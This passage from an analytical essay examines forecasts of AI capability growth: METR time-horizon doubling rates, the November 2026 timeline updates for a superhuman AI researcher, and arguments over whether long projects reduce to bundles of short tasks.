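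Lifland and Jurkovic offered another reason to expect growth to speed up. For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two, because someone who can plan, notice mistakes and recover from them for a month can probably do so for another. They doubted that this carried over fully to AI, which at the time relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Lifland gave a 45% chance to growth that speeds up, 45% to steady growth and 10% to a slowdown.

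If growth speeds up, the required horizon matters less. The gap between the dates implied by Jurkovic's and Lifland's requirements shrinks from 28 months to about eight. But the date then depends heavily on r, about which there is very little data. Kwa points out that changing r alone can move the AI Futures model's date for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Past doublings are a poor guide to r, partly because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale.

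### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. An AI company reaches it roughly when it would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

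| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the automation levels Anthropic has published | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to METR's findings | February 2027 |

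None of the first five methods extrapolates a time horizon. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use staff estimates or recent data from Anthropic and could all be wrong for the same reason.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the full model and deserves the most caution. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. To get the February date, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. If METR's estimate is too high, they kept the wrong ones. The predicted dates are later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and could not reach firm conclusions about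 why their model had been wrong.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome. Without a slowdown, he would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### What a one-year task would be

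A 2,000-hour task in METR's sense would be a year of work that someone could complete from written instructions, with no further contact, and then submit for scoring. Very little year-long work is like that. An engineer with a year to rebuild a company's training software would talk to the people who use it, drop a feature after an experiment failed, and spend months on a problem that nobody foresaw at the start. Lee notes that goals may change as people work, and that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing in the first place.

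According to Kwa, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace a person on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no feedback. He concludes that there is no right interpretation, because METR's tasks contain no back-and-forth with a person. Two forecasters could therefore predict a three-year horizon for the same month and expect very different systems.

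Evaluators can't settle the question by timing people on such tasks either. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $300,000 and take a year, by which time the models' horizons might be ten times as long.

### Whether a project is a bundle of tasks

*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay from Second Thoughts, argues that skill at short projects does not simply extend to long ones. It compares two projects its author helped to lead. Three people built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr, a service for analysing the records of complex web applications, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years.

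At Scalyr, fixing faults one by one would have been hopeless, so engineers had to look at a month of incidents and find one change that would prevent a whole class of them. After its largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new direction and then several years rebuilding its software to match. The author thinks his younger self could not have done this work, and that the habits that had helped him on the small project would often have got in the way.

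He also objects to dividing a project into tasks and giving each to a separate agent. An engineer who finishes one part learns something about the code, the data or the problem, and many small lessons may eventually lead her to rethink the design. If an agent's memory is wiped after each task, the next agent can't use what the previous one learned.

Second Thoughts argues that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. Reaching that threshold from the two-hour time horizon of 2025 required about 16 doublings, which would take until 2035 at seven months each or the early 2030s at four. The essay called these estimates tenuous. The horizon is now 40 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would reach the threshold in about 44 months.

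The number of person-years may exaggerate the requirement. Dozens of engineers worked on Scalyr at the same time, and METR's scale counts only work that has to happen in sequence. Reaching ten years of sequential work would take 3.3 fewer doublings than reaching 100. The essay's reply would presumably be that the work did not divide cleanly, so somebody had to understand how the parts fitted together. Agents can also carry some knowledge between tasks by leaving notes for each other, although the notes capture only the lessons that an agent recognises.

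A reader who does research on language models replied that AI research is easier to automate than the kind of software the essay discusses. In his experience, the average project takes three to four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. He expected that by 2028 AI would be able to do medium-sized projects, which a team of two or three might finish in three to six months. Second Thoughts considered OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 clearly inconsistent with the trend. If a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 870 hours, or five months of work, by March 2028. That is long enough for the reader's average project at a 50% success rate, but the tenfold allowance for context reduces it to about two weeks.

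AI that could complete large projects only when they are self-contained would still matter a great deal. Cotra mentions agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and moved a very large game to a new platform. Each project would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. These projects had exact specifications, and agents do best on that kind of work. A company that could hand all of it to AI would free its engineers to work on fitting the parts of a project together.

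The essay's argument is therefore strong against forecasts that AI will soon replace whole research teams, but much weaker against forecasts that AI will speed up research. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff told METR their research was advancing mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work. If Anthropic has crossed a threshold for the speed of progress, it did so without a system that could lead a year-long project.

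### What experience grades can add

Nobody seems to have published a trend in experience grades comparable to METR's. The UK AI Security Institute's graded results cover only about two years of cybersecurity tasks and cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. Also, a project can take 100 person-years, but preparation time is limited to the length of a career, so two doublings from ten years would reach the end of the scale.

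A forecaster can still extrapolate the success rate within one grade. Models' success rate on the institute's apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% two years later. If the log-odds of success kept rising at that pace, models would reach 90% around the end of 2027. This estimate uses only two data points, and the institute's newer results on cyberattacks suggest an earlier date. It is also an estimate of when models will be dependable at a beginner's work, and is little guide to when they will be dependable at an expert's.

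Grading tasks by the preparation they require is more useful for defining what a forecast covers. Cleaning up a company's old files and developing a new training method might each take 2,000 hours, but the first might require a month's preparation and the second ten years'. A forecast that horizons will reach 2,000 hours in 2028 leaves unclear which of these AI will be able to do. The forecaster could add the success rate she expects on tasks that need ten years' preparation, and evaluators could measure that rate now on short tasks of that grade. If horizons kept doubling while the rate stayed low, she would have reason to expect AI to manage the clean-up in 2028 and the new training method later.
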